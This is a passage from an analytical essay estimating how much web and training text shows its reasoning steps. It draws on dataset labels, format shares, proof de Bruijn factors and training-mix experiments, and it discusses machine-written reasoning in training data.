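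### What the gains measure

Most of the gains from written thoughts are in exam scores. Models usually write out their reasoning in these exams, so practice with written thoughts helps them directly. The scores are good evidence that text with the reasoning filled in is better training material, but weaker evidence about prediction. A model could get much better at writing out steps without getting any better at predicting a conclusion in a single pass when the steps are missing.

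The loss on text with thoughts added doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues' model had a much lower loss per token than the one trained on original documents, but they warn that the two figures aren't comparable, since a model's explanation may simply be easier to predict than a web page. The thoughts also have to be predicted, and for any model of thoughts and text together,

p(thought, text) ≤ p(text)

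Adding a particular thought can therefore never lower the total loss. A fairer test is to train a model on text with thoughts and then measure its loss on new documents without them.

Evidence from tests closer to this is mixed. Ruan and colleagues' models predicted new documents better from one round of the loop to the next. But according to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Ruan and colleagues did not find that adding thoughts lowered the loss in the first place. The later study found that training on documents with inserted thoughts, which averaged 424 tokens, gave a lower loss than training on rephrased copies. It also raises the concern that the model writing the thoughts was passing on its own greater ability.

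None of these measures depends on whether the writer had the thought. One of Ruan and colleagues' documents explains principal component analysis, a way of finding the direction in which data vary most. The writer tells readers to look for the largest sum of squared distances. For this passage, GPT-4o-mini supplied a thought about eigenvectors and the Rayleigh quotient. The thought is mathematically correct and may well help a model to learn, but the writer could have produced the passage without thinking of either concept. Inferred thoughts are also neater and more consistent than a record of someone's search would be.

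In Dong and colleagues' method, the generated thoughts are often explicitly about predicting the text. When a text on vectors reaches the words "go over some", the thoughts cover which words commonly follow that phrase and what educational materials usually do after presenting formulas. The writer presumably just had some examples or steps in mind. In Christiano's terms, the model is thinking in order to predict what a person would say.

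Plans for a whole work are even harder to recover. Ruan and colleagues infer one thought for each chunk from that chunk and the text before it, and they acknowledge that this misses the larger plans behind novels and research papers. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a model choose where in a passage the thoughts should go, but it also works on one limited stretch of text at a time.

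## How common worked reasoning is in the text models learn from

Adding thoughts to web pages makes sense only if the pages lack them. How often they do is hard to measure, because there seems to be no published count of recorded search, tidied derivations, bare conclusions and concealed deliberation in any training collection. But researchers have labelled billions of pages by subject, format and depth of reasoning, and have searched a smaller number for signs of checking and backtracking. Together, these measures allow a rough estimate of how much text includes its reasoning steps, though they are much less useful for estimating how much text leaves those steps hidden.

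### Labels for reasoning depth

The largest set of labels comes from the company Essential AI. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) started with 248.4 billion captured web pages and removed duplicates, non-English pages and poor-quality text. That left 23.6 billion pages, or about 24 trillion tokens. A small language model then labelled every page for subject, format, quality and reasoning depth. The scale for reasoning depth has five levels, plus a label for pages with too little context to judge.

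| Label | What the page contains |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | Facts, with no sign of reasoning about them |
| Basic | Simple analysis with very little explanation |
| Intermediate | Some logical steps that connect ideas, but no deep examples |
| Advanced | Reasoning in several steps, with thorough and well-explained analysis |
| Exceptional | New abstractions or theories, original insights, proofs, or a long chain of thought |

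This scale measures how much reasoning a page shows, whether that reasoning is a tidied derivation or a record of the search for one. A polished proof and a diary of failed attempts at the same proof could both count as exceptional.

Hojel and colleagues do not report what share of pages received each label. One of their checks on the labels gives a clue, though. They compared the small model's labels with those of two larger models on 2,017 random pages, and calculated how often the labels would agree by chance. For reasoning depth, chance agreement was 0.89. If each labeller gives every page a single label, chance agreement is

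Σ_x a_x × b_x

where a_x and b_x are the shares of pages to which the two labellers give label x. The b_x add up to 1, so the sum can't be larger than the largest a_x. Chance agreement of 0.89 would therefore mean that a single label covered at least 89 percent of the pages.

The actual rule was looser, because a labeller could give a page two labels and any overlap counted as agreement. The pages could instead be split between two labels that often appeared together. Either way, most pages are in one or two levels. We can't tell which ones from the figure, but "no reasoning" and "basic" are the most likely, given how much of the web consists of product pages, news and listings. The larger model used to train the small one spread its labels more widely, with a chance agreement of 0.69, so some of the bunching may come from the small model.

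People don't agree closely on such labels either. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 pages for subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over the four categories, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. The same people scored between 0.48 and 0.74 against two large language models, which the researchers took as a reason to use model labels as the reference. The disagreement among people also means that the share of pages labeled "advanced" would depend a good deal on who labeled them.

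### How much sound technical reasoning there is

The collection gives firmer numbers for particular subjects, because Hojel and colleagues published the filters they used to extract pages on mathematics, programming and medicine, and the size of each result. About 116 million pages are labelled as mathematics, which is 0.49 percent of the total. The classifier seems to miss few such pages. On a fresh sample, it recognized 97.6 percent of pages from 42 websites that the researchers had chosen because they were almost entirely mathematical.

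The strictest mathematics filter kept pages that were highly or exceptionally correct and showed at least basic reasoning. It also allowed only certain formats, such as tutorials, reference articles, blogs and forums. The programming and medicine filters were similar, except that programming pages needed at least intermediate reasoning.

| Filter | Pages kept | Share of pages | Tokens kept | Share of tokens |
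|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.8 million | 0.08% | 29 billion | 0.12% |
| Programming | 42.7 million | 0.18% | 145 billion | 0.60% |
| Medicine | 235 million | 1.00% | 433 billion | 1.80% |

Together, the three sets contain at most 1.3 percent of the pages and 2.5 percent of the tokens. They may overlap slightly, since a page on medical statistics could pass two of the filters.

These figures leave out a good deal of reasoning. Only 17 percent of the mathematics pages passed the strict filter, but a page could fail for its format or errors as well as for lack of reasoning. The format rule excluded academic papers, where most published proofs appear. Pages labelled as other subjects also contain mathematical reasoning. When Hojel and colleagues labelled FineMath, a collection other researchers had selected for its mathematics, only 61.9 percent of its pages counted as mathematics,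 and many of the others were about physics or economics. If the rest of the web is similar, pages with substantial mathematics are about 1.6 times as common as the mathematics label suggests, or roughly 0.8 percent of the total.

In other ways, the figures overstate how common reasoning is. A page needs hardly any explanation to count as "basic" reasoning, and most of a page that passes may be about other things. The researchers' largest technical collection can't be used to count pages with reasoning. It contains about a billion pages on science, engineering, medicine and computing, or 4 percent of the total. The researchers describe these pages as exhibiting reasoning, but their published filter removes only pages whose reasoning depth the classifier couldn't judge, so pages labelled "no reasoning" can pass.

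### Checking and backtracking in mathematical text

A page can contain a lot of reasoning without recording a search. In their 2025 work on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues looked for recorded search in 200,000 random documents from FineMath and OpenWebMath, another collection of mathematical web pages. They gave a language model examples of the four searching habits described earlier, which include checking and backtracking, and had it count each one in every document.

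Checking and backtracking were infrequent even in these two collections. This is the best evidence that recorded search is rare, because other researchers had selected the pages in both for their mathematics. Ordinary pages on shopping or sport presumably contain even less recorded search.

The count is an imperfect measure of recorded search. Gandhi and colleagues reported the average number of occurrences per document. An average of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of the documents contain one each, or that a few long forum threads contain dozens. The habits can also appear in text that doesn't record how the writer thought. A textbook author who writes "let us check this by substitution" may have planned the check as part of a tidied lesson. A model looking for phrases of revision could also miss a recorded search, such as when someone tries three methods in a row without commenting on the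 failures.

### An estimate from page types

The format of web pages is another way to estimate how much reasoning the web shows. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. The largest were personal blogs (22.9 percent), product pages (11.5 percent) and news articles (9.0 percent). Tutorials and reference articles each made up 3.6 percent, and academic writing 2.7 percent. Question-and-answer forums, where people often explain what they have already tried, made up no more than 2.7 percent.

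Turning these shares into an estimate requires assuming how much of each format consists of worked steps, meaning text that gives intermediate results or reasons on the way to a conclusion. The ranges in the third column are guesses.

| Format | Share of the collection | Assumed share that is worked steps | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials, reference articles, academic writing | 9.9% | 10 to 40% | 1.0 to 4.0% |
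| Personal blogs, comments, essays and other nonfiction | 37.8% | 2 to 10% | 0.8 to 3.8% |
| Product pages, news, content listings, list articles | 34.9% | 0 to 1% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Everything else, including question-and-answer forums | 17.4% | 1 to 5% | 0.2 to 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 2 to 9% |

On these assumptions, between 2 and 9 percent of web text contains worked reasoning. The guesses for blogs and comments affect the total nearly as much as those for academic writing, because blogs and comments make up so much more of the text. Even the most favourable group, "Tutorials", has an upper limit of 40 percent because it includes cooking recipes, which list steps but rarely the reasons for them.

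The result is consistent with the technical filters, which kept 2.5 percent of tokens. Only part of the text they kept is reasoning, but they left out law, history, philosophy and personal blogs on anything other than mathematics or programming.

Recorded search must be a small fraction of the 2 to 9 percent of web text that shows reasoning, and nearly all the rest is tidied derivation. If that fraction is between 1 and 10 percent, which is another guess, recorded search makes up between 0.02 and 0.9 percent of all web text. The findings from mathematical pages suggest the lower part of that range.

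Concealed deliberation can't be estimated this way. Product pages and organizations' own news make up 14.9 percent of the collection, and their writers often have reasons they would rather not state. That figure indicates where people have a motive to conceal something, but as with the bluffing seller, a reader can't tell from the words alone whether they did.

### Documents outside the web page

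Other sources of text can contain much more reasoning than web pages. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to label more than three billion documents for 18 properties, including a five-level rating of reasoning. Their instructions for that rating distinguish logical argument from a list of steps, so a recipe shouldn't score highly.

In a comparison of four collections of German text, analytical reasoning was about 12 times as common in a collection of PDF files as in FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages. The quality of 21.4 percent of the PDFs was rated excellent, compared with 2.4 percent of the web pages.

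There were only 36 million PDFs, against 496 million web pages. But if each PDF is 12 times as likely to contain analytical reasoning, the PDFs include nearly 90% as many documents with such reasoning as the web pages do. An estimate based on web pages alone could therefore miss almost half of the reasoning available in German.

The comparison depends on one model's judgement. Idahl and colleagues tested their labels against labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than human labels, and they warn that the two sets may share errors. The result may still hold for other languages, because the amount of reasoning varied less than most other properties across German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish web pages.

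### What published proofs leave out

Text that shows its reasoning still skips steps. In mathematics, one can gauge how many by comparing a proof written for people with a version that a computer can check, which must have no gaps. The length of the computer-checked version divided by the length of the original is called the de Bruijn factor, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first languages for such proofs.

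The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for several early formal proofs and found that it was about four. He compressed both versions before comparing them, so that long names and repeated phrases would count for less. If the extra length consisted entirely of steps missing from the published proof, a factor of four would mean that the published proof left out three-quarters of the full argument.

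Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows why fully checked proofs are longer. A textbook can say that the product of the listed primes, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. A fully checked version also has to prove steps that a mathematician fills in without noticing: each prime on the list divides the product, any number that divides both the product and the product plus 1 must divide 1, and no prime divides 1.

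A factor of four is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a reader or a model has to supply. Some of the extra length is bookkeeping that no person would regard as a step, such as stating that a whole number is also a real number. But proof-checking programs can also make formal proofs shorter by filling in routine arguments, so a single command may stand for dozens of steps. Like published proofs, formal proofs also rely on earlier results, and the comparison normally leaves out the libraries that contain them.

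Both versions are also tidied derivations that leave out the approaches the mathematician abandoned, so the de Bruijn factor measures gaps in the argument, not how much of the search is missing. A longer version of Euclid's proof would not make his central idea easier to predict.

### Pages with no reasoning to hide

If 2 to 9 percent of web text shows its reasoning, only some of the other 91 to 98 percent has hidden reasoning behind it. A classifier could reasonably label a list of street addresses, a railway timetable and the moves of a chess game "no reasoning". The list of addresses has no hidden reasoning, because nobody could work out by thinking that the baker is at number 14. The timetable took planning, since someone had to keep trains from meeting on a single track, and the chess players deliberated at nearly every turn.

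Most text without visible reasoning is probably closer to the list of addresses. A blogger describing a holiday mainly reports what happened. Predicting the account takes facts about the trip and a sense of the writer's style, but there may be hardly any intermediate results to work out. The hidden steps in such text are small and scattered. For example, a remark that the family "had to take the later ferry" follows from an arrival time given two sentences earlier.

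A page with advanced reasoning can still leave out some of the thinking behind it. A legal opinion, for example, may carefully argue for a result the judge had reached on other grounds. Pages that show the most reasoning may also omit the most, because their subjects require more thought.

Counting bare conclusions properly would require estimating, for each passage, how much extra computation would help a predictor. Labels for whole pages can't provide this, but the experiments with added thoughts come closer. The results of Zelikman and colleagues suggest that hidden steps help predict only a small share of tokens in ordinary text, although their small model may also have been unable to take advantage of more.

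### Shares of pages, tokens and loss

The share also depends on whether one counts pages or tokens, because pages with worked reasoning tend to be long. The average page in Essential-Web has about 1,000 tokens, while the average is about 1,500 for pages that passed the mathematics filter and about 3,400 for pages that passed the programming filter. Programming pages therefore make up 0.18 percent of the pages but 0.60 percent of the tokens. The share of tokens is more relevant because a model in training predicts tokens.

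A token's effect on training depends in turn on its loss. For any kind of text,

share of loss = share of tokens × average loss on those tokens / average loss on all tokens

Suppose, with invented figures, that worked steps make up 5 percent of tokens and that a model's loss on them averages 1 bit per token, because most follow easily from what came before. On all other text, its loss averages 3 bits per token. The overall average is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3, or 2.9 bits per token. Worked steps contribute 0.05 bits, only about 1.7 percent of the total.

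Bare conclusions can contribute more to the loss than their length suggests, the opposite of worked reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 states a result that the model would predict with 5 fewer bits of loss if the text showed the steps. These tokens are 0.1 percent of the text, but omitting the steps adds 0.005 bits to the average loss, or 0.17 percent of it.

Even the share of loss doesn't show how much a model will learn from a kind of text, because training can't remove some of that loss, such as the part produced by a blogger's free choice of words. As with the earlier measure of training pressure, only the loss that a new computation could remove pushes training toward that computation. The hidden steps in the example would therefore matter more than 0.17 percent suggests, provided the model can learn to work them out.

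### From the web to a training mix

Developers filter web text before training on it, choose how much of each kind to include, and often repeat the parts they value most. Wettig and colleagues measured how two common quality filters change the balance of formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues also searched for a mix of formats that would lower a model's loss on two exams, one testing academic knowledge and the other common sense.

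The last column applies the same assumed ranges as before to each mix.

| Mix | Tutorials, reference, academic | Blogs, comments, nonfiction | Product pages, news, listings | Everything else | Estimated share of worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9.9% | 37.8% | 34.9% | 17.4% | 2 to 9% |
| After the DCLM filter | 16.9% | 49.4% | 12.0% | 21.7% | 3 to 13% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 31.6% | 34.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 4 to 17% |
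| Chosen for the two exams | 43.4% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 7.4% | 5 to 21% |

Filtering for educational pages roughly doubles the estimated share of worked steps. The true increase is probably larger, because the filter also selects better-explained pages within each format. In the mix chosen for the exams, academic writing rose from 2.7 to 16.9 percent. This was close to the limit, since the researchers capped each format's growth at a factor of 6.5, so an unrestricted search might have produced a higher share.

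Tutorials rose to 20.2 percent of the mix when the target exam tested common sense, but only to 5.3 percent when it tested academic knowledge. Developers who select text to improve exam scores therefore also decide, perhaps unintentionally, how much and what kind of worked reasoning their models will see.

The mix of training text can shift much further late in training. Hojel and colleagues trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then on another 80 billion from a single specialized collection. In the run that used their filtered mathematics, that collection supplied a fifth of all the tokens the model saw, although such pages make up only 0.12 percent of web text. The collection contains 29 billion tokens, so the model went through it nearly three times. Afterwards, the model solved 21.3 percent of the school word problems in GSM8K, compared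 with 4.8 percent for a copy that had continued with general text.

A training mix with more computer code contains more exact, step-by-step text but probably also more hidden reasoning. In a second set of experiments, Hojel and colleagues first trained a model on equal amounts of web text and Python programs. A finished program is a precise sequence of steps for a computer to carry out, but it usually contains neither the results of running those steps nor the versions that failed. To predict a line of code, a model may need to work out what value a variable has by then, or what design the programmer had in mind.

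### Reasoning written by machines

Almost all of this evidence describes text from before chatbots were widely used. The page accompanying Essential AI's *Essential-Web* dataset lists 101 web crawls, 89 of them from 2022 or earlier and the last from September 2024. Wettig and colleagues drew their text from the same older crawls. Neither collection can show how much of the web is machine-written today. Hojel and colleagues included a label for machine-generated pages, but its examples are filler and garbled text, so a fluent article by a chatbot would normally get a different label.

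Machine-written pages don't necessarily show more reasoning than human-written ones. People who publish a chatbot's work usually post the finished answer, either a tidied explanation or a bare conclusion, and leave out any chain of thought behind it. A model that learns from many such pages has to predict text without seeing all the reasoning that produced it, as it does with human text, although a machine's reasoning may be more regular and so easier to reconstruct.

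Some developers deliberately add worked reasoning to their training data. Recent open models such as Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron family have trained on reasoning written by other models before their final training as assistants. Hojel and colleagues note that companies that release a model's parameters rarely disclose the composition of its training data, and that disclosure has become less common as datasets have grown.

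A small amount of machine-written reasoning could outweigh all the comparable human writing in a training mix. At the rates above, 10 trillion tokens of ordinary web text contain about 12 billion tokens from pages of sound mathematics with at least basic reasoning, and between 2 and 90 billion tokens of recorded search on all subjects. If a developer added 100 billion tokens in which a model tries approaches, checks them and turns back, the addition would make up 1 percent of the new total. It would still be about eight times the size of the mathematics pages and larger than the highest estimate for recorded search by people.

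A model trained on this mix would learn what a search looks like mainly from text written by other models. That text has the false starts and corrections of a recorded search, but it may not include everything that led to the answer. The model that wrote it could have done some of the work inside its network, as Qwen did when it stopped commenting on its failed attempts at Countdown. Developers also tend to discard attempts that end in a wrong answer, which removes some of the failures that make a record of search informative.

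Much smaller amounts of worked reasoning can change a model's behavior if they come at the right time in training. Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama to check its work and backtrack by training it on rewritten OpenWebMath pages that amounted to only about 0.07 percent of the dataset's size.

Machine-written text also affects which human pages a model sees. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble GPT-4's conversations, and it increased the share of comment sections from 8.3 to 12.4 percent while cutting product pages from 11.5 to 2.8 percent. Some developers have a model rewrite the pages. Hojel and colleagues tested a collection in which Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten the best pages from a large set of mathematical web text. After late training on it, their model solved 27.3 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9.8 percent after training on pages from the same source that had not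 been rewritten. The rewritten collection had also passed through a stricter filter, so the difference can't all be attributed to rewriting.

None of these additions greatly reduces the number of hidden steps. In the 10-trillion-token example, ordinary web text still makes up 99 percent of the mix after the developer adds the machine-written reasoning, and the model still has to predict every bare conclusion in it. Thoughts made up a much larger share of the training text, roughly two-thirds, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but they came after each document and so couldn't help the model predict it.
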